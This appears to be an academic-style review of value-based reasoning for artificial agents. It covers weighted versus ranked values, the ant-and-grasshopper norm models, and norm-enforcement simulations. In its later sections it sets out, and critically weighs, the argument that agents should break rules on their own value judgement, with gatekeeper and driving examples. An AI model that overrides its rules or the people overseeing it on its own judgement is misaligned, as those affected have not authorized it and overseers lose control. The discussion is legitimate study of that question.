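Each value v has a target, T(v), and a current level, S(v), which falls over time if nothing promotes the value. For a goal g, the agent looks for the plan that makes this sum as small as possible:

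Σ sal(v, g) × (max{T(v) − S(v), 0})²

Here S(v) is the level of value v after the plan, and sal(v, g) is its salience, or how much it matters for goal g. Squaring makes large shortfalls count disproportionately, and a value at or above its target adds nothing. Priorities therefore change as needs are met, as with the man on the station platform, for whom refreshment matters less once he has had a drink.

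A program translates the tree into constraints, and a standard solver finds the best path through the tree. The meal problem has 194 variables and 370 constraints, and the solver took about a quarter of a second. Constraints are useful here because choices in different parts of the tree depend on each other. For example, the robot cannot walk to the local shop if it has chosen the multinational. Unlike the method of Luo and colleagues, this one produces no arguments for or against a plan, and several small advantages can together outweigh a large one.

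In the main example, the four values have equal salience and targets of 100. Their current levels are 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. Cranefield and colleagues report that the best choice is local pizza, but their formula gives the frozen meal a better (lower) sum, about 6,554 against 9,521 for local pizza. The frozen meal does better on all three values that are below target, while desire is already above its target. The published figures or the program must contain an error, which readers can notice only by redoing the arithmetic.

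Cranefield and colleagues also require that opposing values are never both important at once. This may be too strict, because whether two values conflict often depends on the options. *On Conforming and Conflicting Values* (Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of choosing between a flimsy table for $100 and a sturdy one for $200. Frugality and quality conflict at those prices, but if the sturdy table is half price, buying it promotes both.

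*Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) describes a more recent method, for embodied agents, that replaces the solver with written instructions. An evaluator receives several complete plans with estimates of how much each would promote the agent's values. It is prompted to pick the plan with the best trade-off between value gain, cost and feasibility, and to justify the choice. The prompt contains no formula for this trade-off, so the result is harder to check than the solver's.

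### A small gain against two large losses

An invented case shows how far these rules can differ. An agent can either do nothing or carry out a plan that promotes safety by 0.2 and demotes progress and privacy by 1 each. Safety ranks first, with a weight of 5, and the other two values each have a weight of 3.

| Rule | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked value | Safety ranks above both objections | Accept |
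| Sets of values, by highest or lowest member | Safety ranks above progress and privacy either way | Accept |
| Degrees of promotion, most important value first | A gain of 0.2 in safety is better than none | Accept |
| Weighted sum | 5 × 0.2 − 3 × 1 − 3 × 1 = −5, against 0 for doing nothing | Reject |
| Squared shortfalls | Depends on the current levels | Either |

Atkinson and Bench-Capon mention that the functions that label transitions and joint actions could return numbers instead of plus and minus signs, but they leave the details to future work. Such degrees of promotion would not change the verdict by themselves. If the agent compares plans on safety first and considers the other values only to break a tie, a plan with even a tiny gain in safety still wins. To reject that plan, the agent needs either a minimum size below which a gain does not count, or a rate at which it trades one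 value for another.

An agent that compares plans by squared shortfalls may accept or reject this plan, depending on where the values start. If all three values start 1 below target, and the weights serve as saliences, the plan raises the sum of squared shortfalls from 11 to 27.2, so the agent rejects it. If progress and privacy start at least 1 above target and safety starts below its target, the losses in progress and privacy add nothing to the sum, so the agent accepts the plan.

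### Orderings or numbers

The main argument for orderings is that people can often say which of two values matters more but not by how much. Someone may be sure that safety matters more than privacy and still have no reason to choose a weight of 5 rather than 8. If a designer demands a figure anyway, the calculation looks more precise than the judgment behind it. Verheij (2016), in *Formalizing value-guided argumentation for ethical systems design*, recalls a similar problem with Bayesian networks, which often need many more probabilities than anyone can reasonably supply.

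False precision matters less if all plausible figures lead to the same verdict. In the invented case, safety would need more than ten times the weight of each other value for the sum to favour the plan. Someone who cannot decide whether to give safety a weight of 5 or 8 can still reject the plan. The degrees are harder to defend than the weights, because it is unclear what one unit of privacy is or why it should be comparable with one unit of safety.

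The argument for using numbers is that small gains should not outweigh large losses. An agent that ranks safety first and always follows its highest-ranked value will accept any loss of privacy for even a small gain in safety. It behaves as if safety had unlimited weight, which is a more extreme assumption than any particular weight. Few people who put safety first would accept this consequence, and most people accept small risks every day for convenience. Numbers also allow several lesser values together to outweigh a greater one, and ten trespasses to count for more than one.

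Another objection to using numbers is that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale exists for comparing them. A weighted sum requires such a scale. The objection also applies to many orderings, including that of Luo and colleagues, who assume that an agent can always compare any two values. Only a partial order, which can leave some pairs unranked, avoids this assumption.

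*CAVA* (McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) uses partial orders for this reason. Its example is a garden sprinkler with two values, functioning and conservation. The designer links functioning to whether the garden has been watered and conservation to whether water has been used, both of which the system can observe. The designer then states which outcome each value favours and, if possible, which value has priority. In the example, functioning has priority, but the designer could leave the two values unranked. The priorities can also change with the context.

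The method also lets a designer rank particular outcomes that affect the same value. If safety and privacy were both measurable aspects of some broader value, the designer could rank avoiding a large loss of privacy above a small gain in safety, without weights. This would resolve part of the invented case, but the designer would have to foresee each such comparison. CAVA compares single options, so it would need an extension to handle plans.

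Other researchers combine numbers with arguments. Yu, Cai and colleagues (2026) formalise an ethical theory by Tucker in which reasons have weights, and use the weights to determine the strength of arguments. They focus on when several options are permissible, which can be hard to see if a method only picks the option with the highest score.

Verheij ranks whole situations instead of values. His case model consists of a set of mutually exclusive cases, each describing a possible situation, and a ranking of those cases that allows ties. A conclusion follows presumptively from some facts if it holds in at least one of the highest-ranked cases that fit those facts.

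In his driving example, the highest-ranked case is to continue driving, the second is to stop abruptly when there is a risk of collision, and the third is to brake carefully when there is a risk of collision and someone is close behind. If the driver knows only that there is a risk of collision, the highest-ranked case that fits is the abrupt stop. If the driver also knows that someone is close behind, only careful braking fits, so the advice changes even though the ranking stays the same.

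In a second example, about values, a driver can drive as fast as possible, drive as safely as possible, or not drive. If the first two options tie at the top, each is a valid choice, but it does not follow that the driver should do both. If one of them ranks higher, only that one is a valid choice.

The ranking can come from numerical scores or from a direct comparison. A designer with weights can score the cases and rank them by score. In the invented example, doing nothing scores 0 and the plan scores −5, so doing nothing ranks higher. A designer without weights can compare the two outcomes directly and rank them. Verheij developed the formalism to link qualitative and numerical reasoning about evidence, but his examples about values use only rankings.

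The model has no rule for turning the importance of each value into a ranking of cases, and the rules in the table differ on this step. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the step by defining a value system as a ranking of alternatives that combines how well each one fits each value, according to how important the values are to the agent. Without such a rule, people have to rank the cases themselves. That is easy for two outcomes, but with ten values, each of which an action either promotes or does not, there are 1,024 combinations.

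## Justifying a rule by the values it serves

Comparing values from scratch takes effort, and most situations resemble ones that somebody has already thought through. The philosopher R.M. Hare therefore saw moral principles as stored conclusions. A person works out a hard case from first principles, then puts the answer "into a not too specific or detailed form" to apply it next time with less thought. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2019), in *Representing Norms with Extended Argumentation Frameworks*, treat norms the same way. Once a group adopts a norm, it expects its members to follow the norm without reopening the arguments that led to it. But anyone who wants to justify, criticise or change the norm can go back to the values and redo the reasoning.

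According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, Hare later held that everyone switches between a "critical" role, in which people work out what would best satisfy everyone's preferences, and an "intuitive" one, in which they follow simple principles. Simple principles are useful because people are ignorant and good at deceiving themselves. A principle that allowed adultery when a marriage was ending anyway might do more good than a flat ban if people applied it honestly, but some would convince themselves that their marriage was ending.

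The philosophers Bernard Williams and J.L. Mackie objected that people who know a principle is only a useful simplification can't also treat it as binding. Hare had anticipated this in 1981, arguing that a military commander can think about tactics, general principles of war and the aim of victory at once. The objection matters for artificial agents too, because an agent that redoes the reasoning behind a norm whenever the norm is inconvenient gains little from it.

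### The ant and the grasshopper

Bench-Capon and Modgil draw their main example from two old stories. In Aesop's fable, an ant works all summer while a grasshopper sings. When winter comes, the grasshopper begs for food, the ant refuses, and the grasshopper dies. In the parable of the Prodigal Son, a son wastes his inheritance, but his father takes him back. Both stories fit the same transition system with values and differ only in the choices the characters make.

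Each state has a five-digit code. The first two digits show whether the ant and the grasshopper are alive, and the next two show how much food each has (0 for none, 1 for enough, 2 for a surplus). The last digit is 1 in summer and 0 in winter. These are the states that matter most:

| State | How the agents reach it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| q1 (11001) | The story starts here | Each agent works or plays |
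| q2 (11000) | Both play | Both starve |
| q3 (11220) | Both work | Both eat |
| q5 (11110) | Both eat in q3, or the ant gives food in q6 | Both feast, and summer returns |
| q6 (11200) | The ant works and the grasshopper plays | The grasshopper asks for food, and the ant gives it or refuses |

Uneaten food spoils by the end of winter, so nobody can live off an earlier year's work. The values are life and pleasure, which the model records separately for each agent. In q1, an agent thinking about its own life and pleasure has four arguments:

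- A: Don't play, because that puts your life at risk.
- B: Work, because that makes pleasure possible later.
- C: Play, because it is a pleasure now.
- D: Don't work, because work is unpleasant.

Since the agent must either work or play, A and B conflict with C and D. If the agent ranks life above pleasure, A defeats both C and D, and the agent works. If it ranks pleasure first, the ordering doesn't decide between work and play, because B, C and D all rest on pleasure. The agent then has to choose between pleasure now and pleasure later. An agent that plays all summer might survive, but only if the other agent works and is willing to share.

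Bench-Capon and Modgil see nothing immoral in either working or playing in itself, since a short and happy life may be as reasonable as a long and tedious one. They justify a norm by its effect on the group. If both agents always work, they can cycle through q1, q3 and q5 indefinitely, but if both play, both die. This supports a work rule, which forbids playing in the summer. Agents will still be tempted to play if they expect others to feed them, so the group also needs a refusal rule, which forbids giving food to anyone who played.

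### Justice and mercy

The values of life and pleasure are enough to justify the work rule, but the refusal rule also requires the ant to rank its own pleasure above another's life. In q6, the argument for giving food rests on the grasshopper's life, and the argument for refusing rests on the ant's pleasure in feasting on its store. Atkinson and Bench-Capon had earlier described moral behaviour as not putting a lesser value for oneself above a more important value for someone else, and by that standard the ant is behaving badly.

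Bench-Capon, in *Value-Based Reasoning and Norms*, therefore adds justice as a value. Refusing food promotes justice because it punishes the grasshopper for breaking the work rule. An ant that ranks justice above the grasshopper's life can therefore refuse without being selfish. This value depends on the work rule already existing, since otherwise there is no offence.

The father in the parable needs another value, mercy, which giving food promotes. If he ranks mercy above justice, he feeds his son. A society that always fed idlers would give them no reason to change, but the son repents, and the father expects him to work in future. A compromise is to require people to grant a first request for food and forbid them to grant later ones. The model then has to record past offences, because 11200 does not distinguish a first offence from a fifth.

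The diagram does not quite fit the argument for refusing. Giving food leads to q5, the state that two workers reach after eating, where the only available action is to feast. An ant that shares its food therefore still feasts, so pleasure gives it no reason to refuse. The model needs a separate state for an ant that has given its surplus away.

### What happens when nobody punishes

Bench-Capon's case for the refusal rule rests on simulations in which norms collapse unless agents punish violations. Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues re-examined the best known of these, published by the political scientist Robert Axelrod in 1986, in *Establishing Norms with Metanorms in Distributed Computational Systems* (2015). In Axelrod's simulation, twenty agents each get four chances per round to break a norm. An agent that breaks it gains 3 points, and every other agent loses 1. If another agent sees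 the violation and punishes it, the violator loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2. Bolder agents are more likely to break the norm, and more vengeful agents are more likely to punish violations. Successful agents multiply, unsuccessful ones disappear, and mutations occasionally change an agent's traits.

Only one of Axelrod's five runs even partly established the norm. Axelrod then added a metanorm, under which agents also punish those who fail to punish, and the norm became established. But those runs lasted only 100 generations. When Mahmoud and colleagues extended the simulation to a million, the norm always collapsed without the metanorm, and it collapsed in 128 of 1,000 runs with it. An earlier study had found that the norm collapsed in about 70% of runs with the metanorm. The main difference between the studies was whether the program copied every agent once or twice when all of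 them had the same score, so neither figure is much evidence about real societies.

The norm can collapse because agents lose little by being less vengeful when hardly anyone breaks it. Vengefulness can then drift downwards, and a single bold mutant can prosper and spread. Mahmoud and colleagues prevented this by letting agents adjust their behaviour gradually based on their own results.

These findings support the refusal rule only in part. Agents in the simulation need pressure to punish because they lose points by punishing, whereas the ant loses nothing by refusing food. The ant's reason not to refuse is that the grasshopper would die, which the simulation does not represent. There is also no third agent to punish an ant that gives food away. The simulations suggest that a norm needs some form of punishment, but not that the punishment must be starvation.

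### Agreements and a paid singer

A society with only these two rules can last, but Bench-Capon describes how its members might criticise it. They might say that the pleasure of feasting only makes up for the unpleasantness of work, that nobody can choose how to live, and that the rules forbid singing, which some would call a higher pleasure than feasting. To take account of these criticisms, the modeller has to distinguish singing from idleness and divide pleasure into bodily pleasure, culture and frivolity.

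Suppose the ants enjoy the singing and promise food in winter in return. They now need a rule that people must keep agreements, and a new value, honesty, which keeping an agreement promotes and breaking it demotes. The model has to record who has money and who owes what, and "ask" and "give" become "buy" and "sell". A worker could then sell half the surplus for two years and spend the third year playing, or two friends could take turns supporting each other. The work rule can then require everyone either to work or to do something others will pay for.

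Honesty has to rank high, because some other value will usually provide a reason to break an agreement. One ordering that Bench-Capon and Modgil propose for such a society puts life first, honesty second and justice sixth. The refusal rule depended on ranking justice above the grasshopper's life, so under this ordering the ant should feed even a grasshopper that could have worked. However, they still want to distinguish people who cannot work from people who will not.

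### Choosing rules without knowing one's place

The 2019 version takes a different starting point, the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls argued that fair rules are those that people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will have in society. A child who cuts a cake and lets another child choose first has a similar reason to cut evenly. Bench-Capon and Modgil model the veil by removing information from the diagram, so that it shows either one unidentified agent or the community as a whole. They then apply Rawls's difference principle, which they interpret as choosing the option in which the worst-off agent does best:

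| Option | What happens to the worst-off agent |
|---|---|
| Both work | It works and keeps its food |
| Both play | It dies |
| One works and shares | It works and gives some of its food away |
| One works and refuses to share | It dies |

The best option is for both to work, which justifies the work rule. The same reasoning favours cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the worst-off player does best when both cooperate.

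The difference principle does not justify the refusal rule, however. Once the grasshopper has played, the worst-off agent lives if the ant shares and dies if it refuses, so the principle favours sharing. Bench-Capon and Modgil defend refusal separately, as a deterrent. They compare the work rule to taxation, which people generally accept although many try to avoid paying their share.

They also look for a firmer basis for the values, which they admit researchers have tended to choose "in a rather ad hoc fashion". They treat values as needs and rank them by psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy, which has five levels: physical needs, safety, belonging, esteem and self-fulfilment. Food is on the first level, communal feasting on the third and the pleasure of play on the fifth. Since lower levels come first, the agent should work. In an extended argumentation framework, Maslow's theory can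 be an argument for this ordering.

This version has trouble with the refusal rule too. Maslow's hierarchy ranks one person's needs and provides no way to weigh them against another's. If the ant applied it to both of them anyway, the grasshopper's need for food would outrank the ant's need for a feast. Bench-Capon and Modgil reach the opposite result by counting only the ant's needs, which gives no weight to the grasshopper's hunger, the most basic need in the situation. Punishing offenders serves the ant's need for law and order, which is on the second level and so takes priority over compassion, which is on the third.

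Maslow's hierarchy is more useful for explaining why societies share basic norms but differ over exceptions. Most societies excuse people who cannot work. Some also support bards, priests or cathedral builders, who mainly serve the community's need for belonging. The hierarchy cannot rank these exceptions against each other, so which ones a society accepts depends on what it values.

### Adding values to fit the rule

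Justice was added to the model because the original values gave the wrong answer, and a modeller could defend much worse rules by adding values in the same way. In Bench-Capon's feudal version of the story, a few powerful agents don't need to work because they can seize food, while everyone else has to work. To keep this society stable, he adds deference, a value that the powerless promote by working for their masters. If a modeller can add a value whenever a rule needs one, almost any rule can be justified, so deriving a rule from values proves very little.

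Bench-Capon and Modgil's later version partly answers this objection. Maslow's list limits which values a modeller can use, although the treatment of the grasshopper shows that the modeller still has a lot of freedom. The veil of ignorance is a stronger test, because people who might turn out to be serfs have good reason to reject a rule that favours lords. Bench-Capon also proposes meta-values, which apply to orderings of values rather than actions. Greed, for example, is an undue preference for one's own wealth, though somebody still has to decide when a preference is undue.

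### Rules that nobody reasoned out

Many norms did not come from reasoning about values. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) cites a result by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour in a group, so a group's customs depend partly on accident. One of the paper's examples is sharecropping, in which a labourer pays the landowner with part of the crop. The arrangement spreads the risk of a bad harvest, which helps explain why it is common. But in a survey of over 300 Indian villages, nearly everyone within a village used the same terms, while terms differed between villages with similar soil and rainfall.

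Values can explain why a village has a rule about shares without explaining the rule's exact terms. Similarly, safety is a reason for everyone to drive on the same side of the road, but not for choosing the left over the right. Once a country has settled on the left, safety is a good reason to drive on the left. So values can justify a norm that arose by accident, but that justification shouldn't be mistaken for the norm's history.

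*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) discusses "silly rules", which have no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare. Among the Awá people of Brazil, for example, men use dark feathers on their arrows and mock the one man who uses bright ones. In the paper's simulations, silly rules gave group members more chances to see who was willing to punish violations. When the rules were only a small burden, groups with many of them were more likely than groups with few to survive unfounded doubts about whether members would punish violations. They also broke up faster when punishers really had become too rare. When enforcement was a heavy burden, groups with many silly rules collapsed. Because the benefit comes from the whole set of rules, someone who asked which value the feather rule serves could easily miss it.

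Simulations like Axelrod's also explain why norms last, using only payoffs, boldness and vengefulness, with no mention of values. Bench-Capon and Modgil accept that simulations may explain how the first norms emerge, but object that simulations based on games simplify a great deal, assume that agents are much alike, and fit badly with how people play in experiments. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that a society in which norms emerge is not necessarily better than one in which they don't. In Anagnou and Salge's example of pricing software, learning algorithms kept prices above the competitive level and punished price cuts with temporary price wars. Payoffs explain why the high prices lasted, but to judge whether a new seller's agent should go along with them, one has to consider how they affect buyers.

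## Deciding whether to follow or break a rule

A norm can be well justified and still give a bad result in a particular case. For example, a ban on vehicles in a park protects visitors, but it could also keep an ambulance from reaching one who needs it. An agent in such a case has to decide whether to obey the norm or break it before it acts, and there may be several ways to break it. Whether the agent can make this choice depends on how its designers built the norm into it.

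### Four designs

Suppose that nobody thought of ambulances when designing the gatekeeper. Four common designs would then behave as follows:

| Design | What the agent has | What it does when the ambulance arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Regimentation | No action that would break the norm | Keeps the gate shut |
| Rules with sanctions | The norm and a penalty for breaking it | Opens if it expects to gain more than the penalty costs |
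| Norms as reasons | The norm, its own goals and preferences between them | Opens if it already prefers some goal, such as saving a life, to obeying the ban |
| Reasoning from values | The values behind the norm and an ordering of values | Opens if it recognises that a life is at risk and ranks life above quiet |

A designer regiments a norm in a transition system by deleting the forbidden step. In the story of the ant and the grasshopper, deleting the step in which the ant gives food enforces the moral of the fable, while deleting the step in which it refuses enforces the moral of the parable. Bench-Capon and Modgil accept in *When and How to Violate Norms* that this can work in a closed system simple enough to model completely, but in *Norms and Extended Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) they object that regimentation reduces "should not" to "cannot". It also makes permissions pointless,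 because agents may already take every step that remains.

Sanctions leave the forbidden action available but attach a penalty to it. Bench-Capon and Modgil distinguish penalties that compensate, such as a library fine that makes a late return acceptable to the library, from penalties that deter, which rely on the agent's self-interest to make it obey. Not every agent that represents norms can weigh a penalty against the benefit of a violation. *Engineering norm aware BDI agents* describes an earlier design, by Meneguzzi and Luck, in which obligations add goals and prohibitions suppress plans, so the agent can never choose to violate a norm. The newer agent in that paper can either add buying a ticket to its travel plan or knowingly travel without one and risk the fine. *Practical reasoning with norms for autonomous software agents* applies similar reasoning to whole plans, comparing the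 utility gained from goals with the utility lost through violations.

An agent can't tell from the size of a penalty why the norm exists. Suppose the gatekeeper loses 100 units for each vehicle it admits, and saving a patient is worth 1,000 units to it. It opens the gate for the ambulance, but also for a delivery driver who pays it 150. If the penalty is raised to 2,000, it opens the gate for neither. Bench-Capon and Modgil point out that penalties discourage justified violations as well as unjustified ones. Whoever imposes the penalty could waive it, but only if they agree that the violation was justified, and the authorities that punished Gandhi and Mandela did not agree. But agents that expect to escape punishment may break the norm without a good reason.

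### Weighing norms against goals

Oren, in *Argument Schemes for Normative Practical Reasoning*, treats norms as soft constraints that an agent weighs against its goals. Each norm has a target, who is supposed to obey it, and a creditor, whose preference it expresses. The norm affects the target only indirectly, because the creditor may punish a violation or because the target cares about what the creditor wants.

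Oren's agents compare complete paths through a transition system, using nine argument schemes:

- **AS1:** The agents should carry out this sequence of joint actions.
- **AS2:** This sequence is better than another because it achieves a goal that the other does not.
- **AS3:** This sequence is worse than another because it violates a norm that the other does not.
- **AS4:** A permission cancels the violation.
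- **AS5 to AS9:** An agent prefers one goal to another, a goal to obeying a norm, obeying a norm to a goal, one violation to another, or one situation to another.

Every possible sequence gets an AS1 argument, and these arguments all attack each other because the agents can carry out only one sequence. The other schemes give reasons for preferring one sequence to another. As in Modgil's extended frameworks, a preference attacks an attack, so the argument for the less preferred sequence can no longer defeat the argument for the preferred one.

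In Oren's example, a woman can visit her sick mother in hospital or go to work, and her boss can fire her or not. She wants to see her mother and keep her job, while the boss wants the work done. The boss is obliged not to fire her, but is permitted to if she misses work. These facts leave several preferred extensions, so the agents have not yet reached a decision.

Oren reports that if she ranks visiting her mother above her job, only one path remains, in which she makes the visit and the boss keeps her on. This seems to require a further preference, because going to work would also keep her job and satisfy the boss. The result is odd in any case, and Oren attributes this to the boss having permission to fire her but no stated wish to do so. Oren then gives the boss the goal that she keeps her job if she works and loses it if she doesn't. With this goal added, she loses her job if she visits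 her mother.

An agent of this kind can break a norm deliberately and name the goal that justified it. But someone has to tell it which matters more whenever a goal and a norm might conflict. A gatekeeper with no preference between saving a stranger and obeying the ban would find both paths acceptable and could not decide between them. Oren also merges all the agents' preferences into one set, which hides that an agent may have to settle for less because of what others do. The number of arguments can grow exponentially with the size of the transition system, so Oren considers converting a whole system practical only for small ones.

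Oren suggests adding values as a next step. A designer who ordered the values would not have to compare every goal with every norm, because the agent could apply that ordering to any action whose effects on the values it can work out.

### The argument for justified violation

Bench-Capon and Modgil's case for the fourth design has four premises:

1. An agent in an open world will meet situations that its designers did not foresee.
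2. In some of them, obeying a norm will demote the value that the norm serves, or a more important one.
3. In some of those cases, the agent should break the norm.
4. There are often several ways to break a norm, and some are worse than others.

They conclude that the agent must be able to work out when and how to break a norm. To do this, it needs a way of deciding what to do that does not depend on the norms.

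Designers will almost certainly miss something. AI researchers met the same problem decades ago with rules such as "birds fly". Penguins, birds with broken wings and birds with their feet set in concrete are all exceptions, and one can always think of another. But the models of agents that reason from values can have the same gaps, so the argument supports reasoning from values only for agents that can also extend their models when something new happens.

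A single example, such as the ambulance, is enough to establish the second premise. Bench-Capon and Modgil compare this premise to the theory of the second best in economics. Rules that produce the best result in an ideal world may produce a worse one when the world is not ideal, such as when somebody else has already broken a rule. For instance, a driver who meets a car on the wrong side of the road may have to leave their own lane to avoid it.

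The third premise depends on the ordering of values, which may permit a violation without requiring it. Suppose the ant has promised the grasshopper food in return for singing, and then the harvest fails. The ant will starve if it keeps its promise, and the grasshopper will starve if it doesn't. Thomas Aquinas held that a person in urgent need may lawfully take someone else's property if there is no other remedy. The ant could cite this in its defence, but Bench-Capon and Modgil note that it would equally justify the grasshopper in stealing from the ant. They conclude that the ant can justify either choice. Lawmakers have often been stricter than Aquinas. Victorian England, for example, transported people for stealing food.

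The conclusion goes a little further than the premises, which show that somebody should be able to set the norm aside, but not that the agent should. A gatekeeper, for example, could telephone the park's owner for permission. The argument is strongest when there is no time to ask, as often happens on the road.

### An obstacle in the road

Bench-Capon and Modgil illustrate their argument with the British rule that drivers must keep left. The rule serves safety and progress by preventing collisions, but drivers cross to the right on almost every journey to pass parked cars, roadworks and cyclists. The law provides for many such cases, but Bench-Capon and Modgil count every departure from the main rule as a violation because no list of exceptions can be complete.

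They describe each situation with four digits:

- **Obstacle:** 0 for none, 1 for slow-moving, 2 for stationary.
- **Oncoming car:** 0 for none, 1 if it can stop safely, 2 if it cannot.
- **Own car:** 0 if it can stop safely, 1 if it cannot.
- **Collision:** 0 for none, 1 if there has been one.

In state 2100, a stationary obstacle blocks the driver's lane, another car is approaching, both cars can stop, and nobody has crashed. Each car can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, which gives 25 joint actions, labelled J1 to J25. The values are the progress and safety of each driver and the safety of pedestrians.

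| The driver's own car | The oncoming car | Joint actions | Values demoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues or slows down, and hits the obstacle | Does anything | J1–J10 | Own progress and safety |
| Stops | Does anything | J11–J15 | Own progress |
| Changes lane | Continues or slows down, causing a head-on collision | J16, J17 | Both drivers' progress and safety |
| Changes lane | Stops | J18 | The other driver's progress |
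| Changes lane | Changes lane | J19 | The other driver's progress and safety |
| Changes lane | Mounts the pavement | J20 | Possibly pedestrians' safety |
| Mounts the pavement | Does anything | J21–J25 | Possibly pedestrians' safety |

A car that mounts the pavement may hit pedestrians whatever the other car does, so J5, J10 and J15 endanger them too.

The driver obeys the rule in J1 to J15, but all of these demote the driver's progress, one of the values the rule is meant to serve, which is a reason to consider breaking it. If the driver changes lane, though, everyone is safe only if the other car stops. A driver who ranks safety above progress should therefore stop, since this protects their own safety and only delays them. A more reckless driver might change lane and hope for J18. Bench-Capon and Modgil point out that this relies on the other driver being less reckless, which can't be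 true for both drivers if they both reason this way.

The case for stopping is stronger if the driver also considers the other person's progress. Even in J18, the driver gets past only by making the other car wait. Suppose a delay is a loss of 1 unit, whoever suffers it, and a head-on collision is a loss of 1,000. Then changing lane can never be better than stopping, because at best it moves the delay from one driver to the other. If the driver gives the other's delay half weight, changing lane is better only when the driver is more than 99.95% sure that the other car will stop.

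Once the oncoming car has passed, the state is 2000. Changing lane now demotes nothing, while stopping still demotes progress and mounting the pavement still puts pedestrians at risk. The driver should therefore now break the rule by changing lane. Any ordering of safety and progress gives this result, so drivers who disagree about the importance of progress can still agree on it.

The values in this example determine both whether to break the rule and how, but the designer listed the obstacle, the oncoming car and all 25 joint actions in advance, and could have written "keep left unless your lane is blocked and the other is clear" instead. Changing one digit of the state gives a harder case, 2110, in which the driver's own car cannot stop safely, so every option puts somebody's safety at risk. Ranking safety above progress doesn't help here, because the driver needs to know how likely each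 kind of harm is and how to compare danger to themselves with danger to others.

### Keeping an exception for later cases

An agent that has found a good reason to break a norm should not have to work it out again. Bench-Capon and Modgil store such reasons in an extended argumentation framework, where the norm is an argument that attacks the argument for the forbidden action, and an exception attacks that attack. For example, "keep left" attacks "change lane", and "your lane is blocked and the other is clear" attacks that attack. The driver can then choose between the actions on their merits.

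On this account, an agent that uses an exception to a norm does not violate the norm, because the norm does not apply to the case. The norm also remains undefeated. An agent violates a norm when another argument defeats the norm itself, and that argument then justifies or at least excuses the agent. If the same situation keeps arising, people can record the excuse as an exception.

Permissions also have a purpose here, because an exception that attacks only the norm's attack permits the forbidden action without requiring it. The exception makes the action compulsory only if it also attacks the argument for doing what the norm requires. For example, an emergency at the park gate could merely free the gatekeeper from the ban on opening it. If the emergency also defeated the argument for keeping the gate shut, the gatekeeper would have to open it. The rest of the group also learn from a permission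 that they need not punish the person who uses it.

Bench-Capon and Modgil use an example from American law to show how exceptions accumulate. They represent the Fourth Amendment's protection of privacy as an attack on the argument that police should search to enforce the law, and a warrant as an attack on that attack. In *Carroll v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court added an exception for cars, because a car carrying contraband could leave the area before the police obtained a warrant.

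It was then unclear whether the exception still held when the police had time to get a warrant. The Court sometimes allowed such searches, even of a car already at a police station, apparently because people expect less privacy in cars. In the framework, the argument that a warrant was possible attacks the exception, and the lower expectation of privacy attacks that attack. If the car is parked on private land, that fact defeats the claim that people expect less privacy, and the police need a warrant again.

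Recording the reasons in this way helps decide later cases. When the police searched a motor home, the justices could ask whether people expect as much privacy there as in their luggage or as little as in a car. The majority treated it as a car because it was in use as a vehicle. But each recorded exception is also a general rule, so it can fail in the same way as the norm it qualifies.

### What can go wrong

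An agent that can break rules may break one it should have followed. Suppose an obstacle blocks a car's lane and the car's sensors miss an oncoming vehicle. A system that always keeps left will stop behind the obstacle, while one that reasons from values may pull out and collide with the vehicle. Ranking the values wrongly can have similar effects, and every copy of the agent will repeat the mistake.

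Genuine exceptions are rare, which makes this worse. Suppose one in every thousand drivers at the park gate has a real emergency, and the gatekeeper judges 99% of both emergencies and ordinary requests correctly. Out of 100,000 requests, it correctly admits 99 vehicles and wrongly admits 999, so about ten out of every eleven violations are mistakes. This may still be acceptable, because 99 patients get an ambulance and the mistakes only cause some noise. The same accuracy would be disastrous for an agent deciding whether to pull out in front of other cars, because it would be risking a life to save a few seconds.

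Another reason to follow a rule is that it makes behaviour predictable. Keeping left is useful mainly because everyone does it, so a driver can pass an oncoming car at speed without knowing anything about the other driver's values. If drivers each decided afresh which side to use, they would have to predict each other's reasoning, and even well-intentioned decisions could end in a crash. An agent that breaks such a norm burdens others even when nothing goes wrong. Published exceptions reduce this burden because people can learn to expect them.

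Letting an agent break rules also risks the self-deception that Hare feared in people, because an agent that ranks its user's convenience highly may find excuses too easily. Other people can exploit the permission too. Someone who wants to drive into the park can falsely tell the gatekeeper that somebody inside is having a heart attack, whereas a bollard would block the car regardless. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest that an agent with a good reason can break the norm and either accept the penalty as worth incurring or expect the authorities to waive it. Having to accept the penalty discourages people from using weak excuses, but an artificial agent's owner pays its fine, so the fine will deter the agent only if the designer makes the agent care about it.

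It is also unclear who can authorize an agent to break a rule. Bench-Capon and Modgil treat software agents as proxies that act on the values of the people they represent. A car may therefore have its owner's permission to cross the line, but the oncoming driver and the pedestrians have not agreed to this. A group can later adopt or reject the exception, but that is too late to protect anyone harmed by the first violation.

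However, rigid obedience can also cause harm, which is easier to overlook because the agent did nothing forbidden. The patient in the park dies even though the gatekeeper followed every instruction. A car that never leaves its lane waits behind a parked lorry until somebody moves the lorry. Rules can also conflict. If one rule requires medical help for the patient and another keeps vehicles out, an agent cannot obey both. Unless somebody has decided in advance which rule takes priority, the agent cannot resolve the conflict by obedience alone.

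The objections don't refute the argument for justified violation, but they limit where it applies. A designer has good reason to make a norm unbreakable if a mistaken violation would be catastrophic and justified exceptions are very rare. If mistakes are mild and reversible, and obedience sometimes has very bad consequences, the agent should be able to use its own judgment. If there is time to ask a responsible person, asking avoids much of the risk of wrongly breaking the norm or wrongly following it.

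### Rules and judgment in language models

Developers of language models face the same choice, but they work with written guidance and training instead of argumentation frameworks. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced a revision on 29 October 2026, explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to act well in situations their instructions don't explicitly cover. It adds that models must also stay faithful to human intent and oversight.

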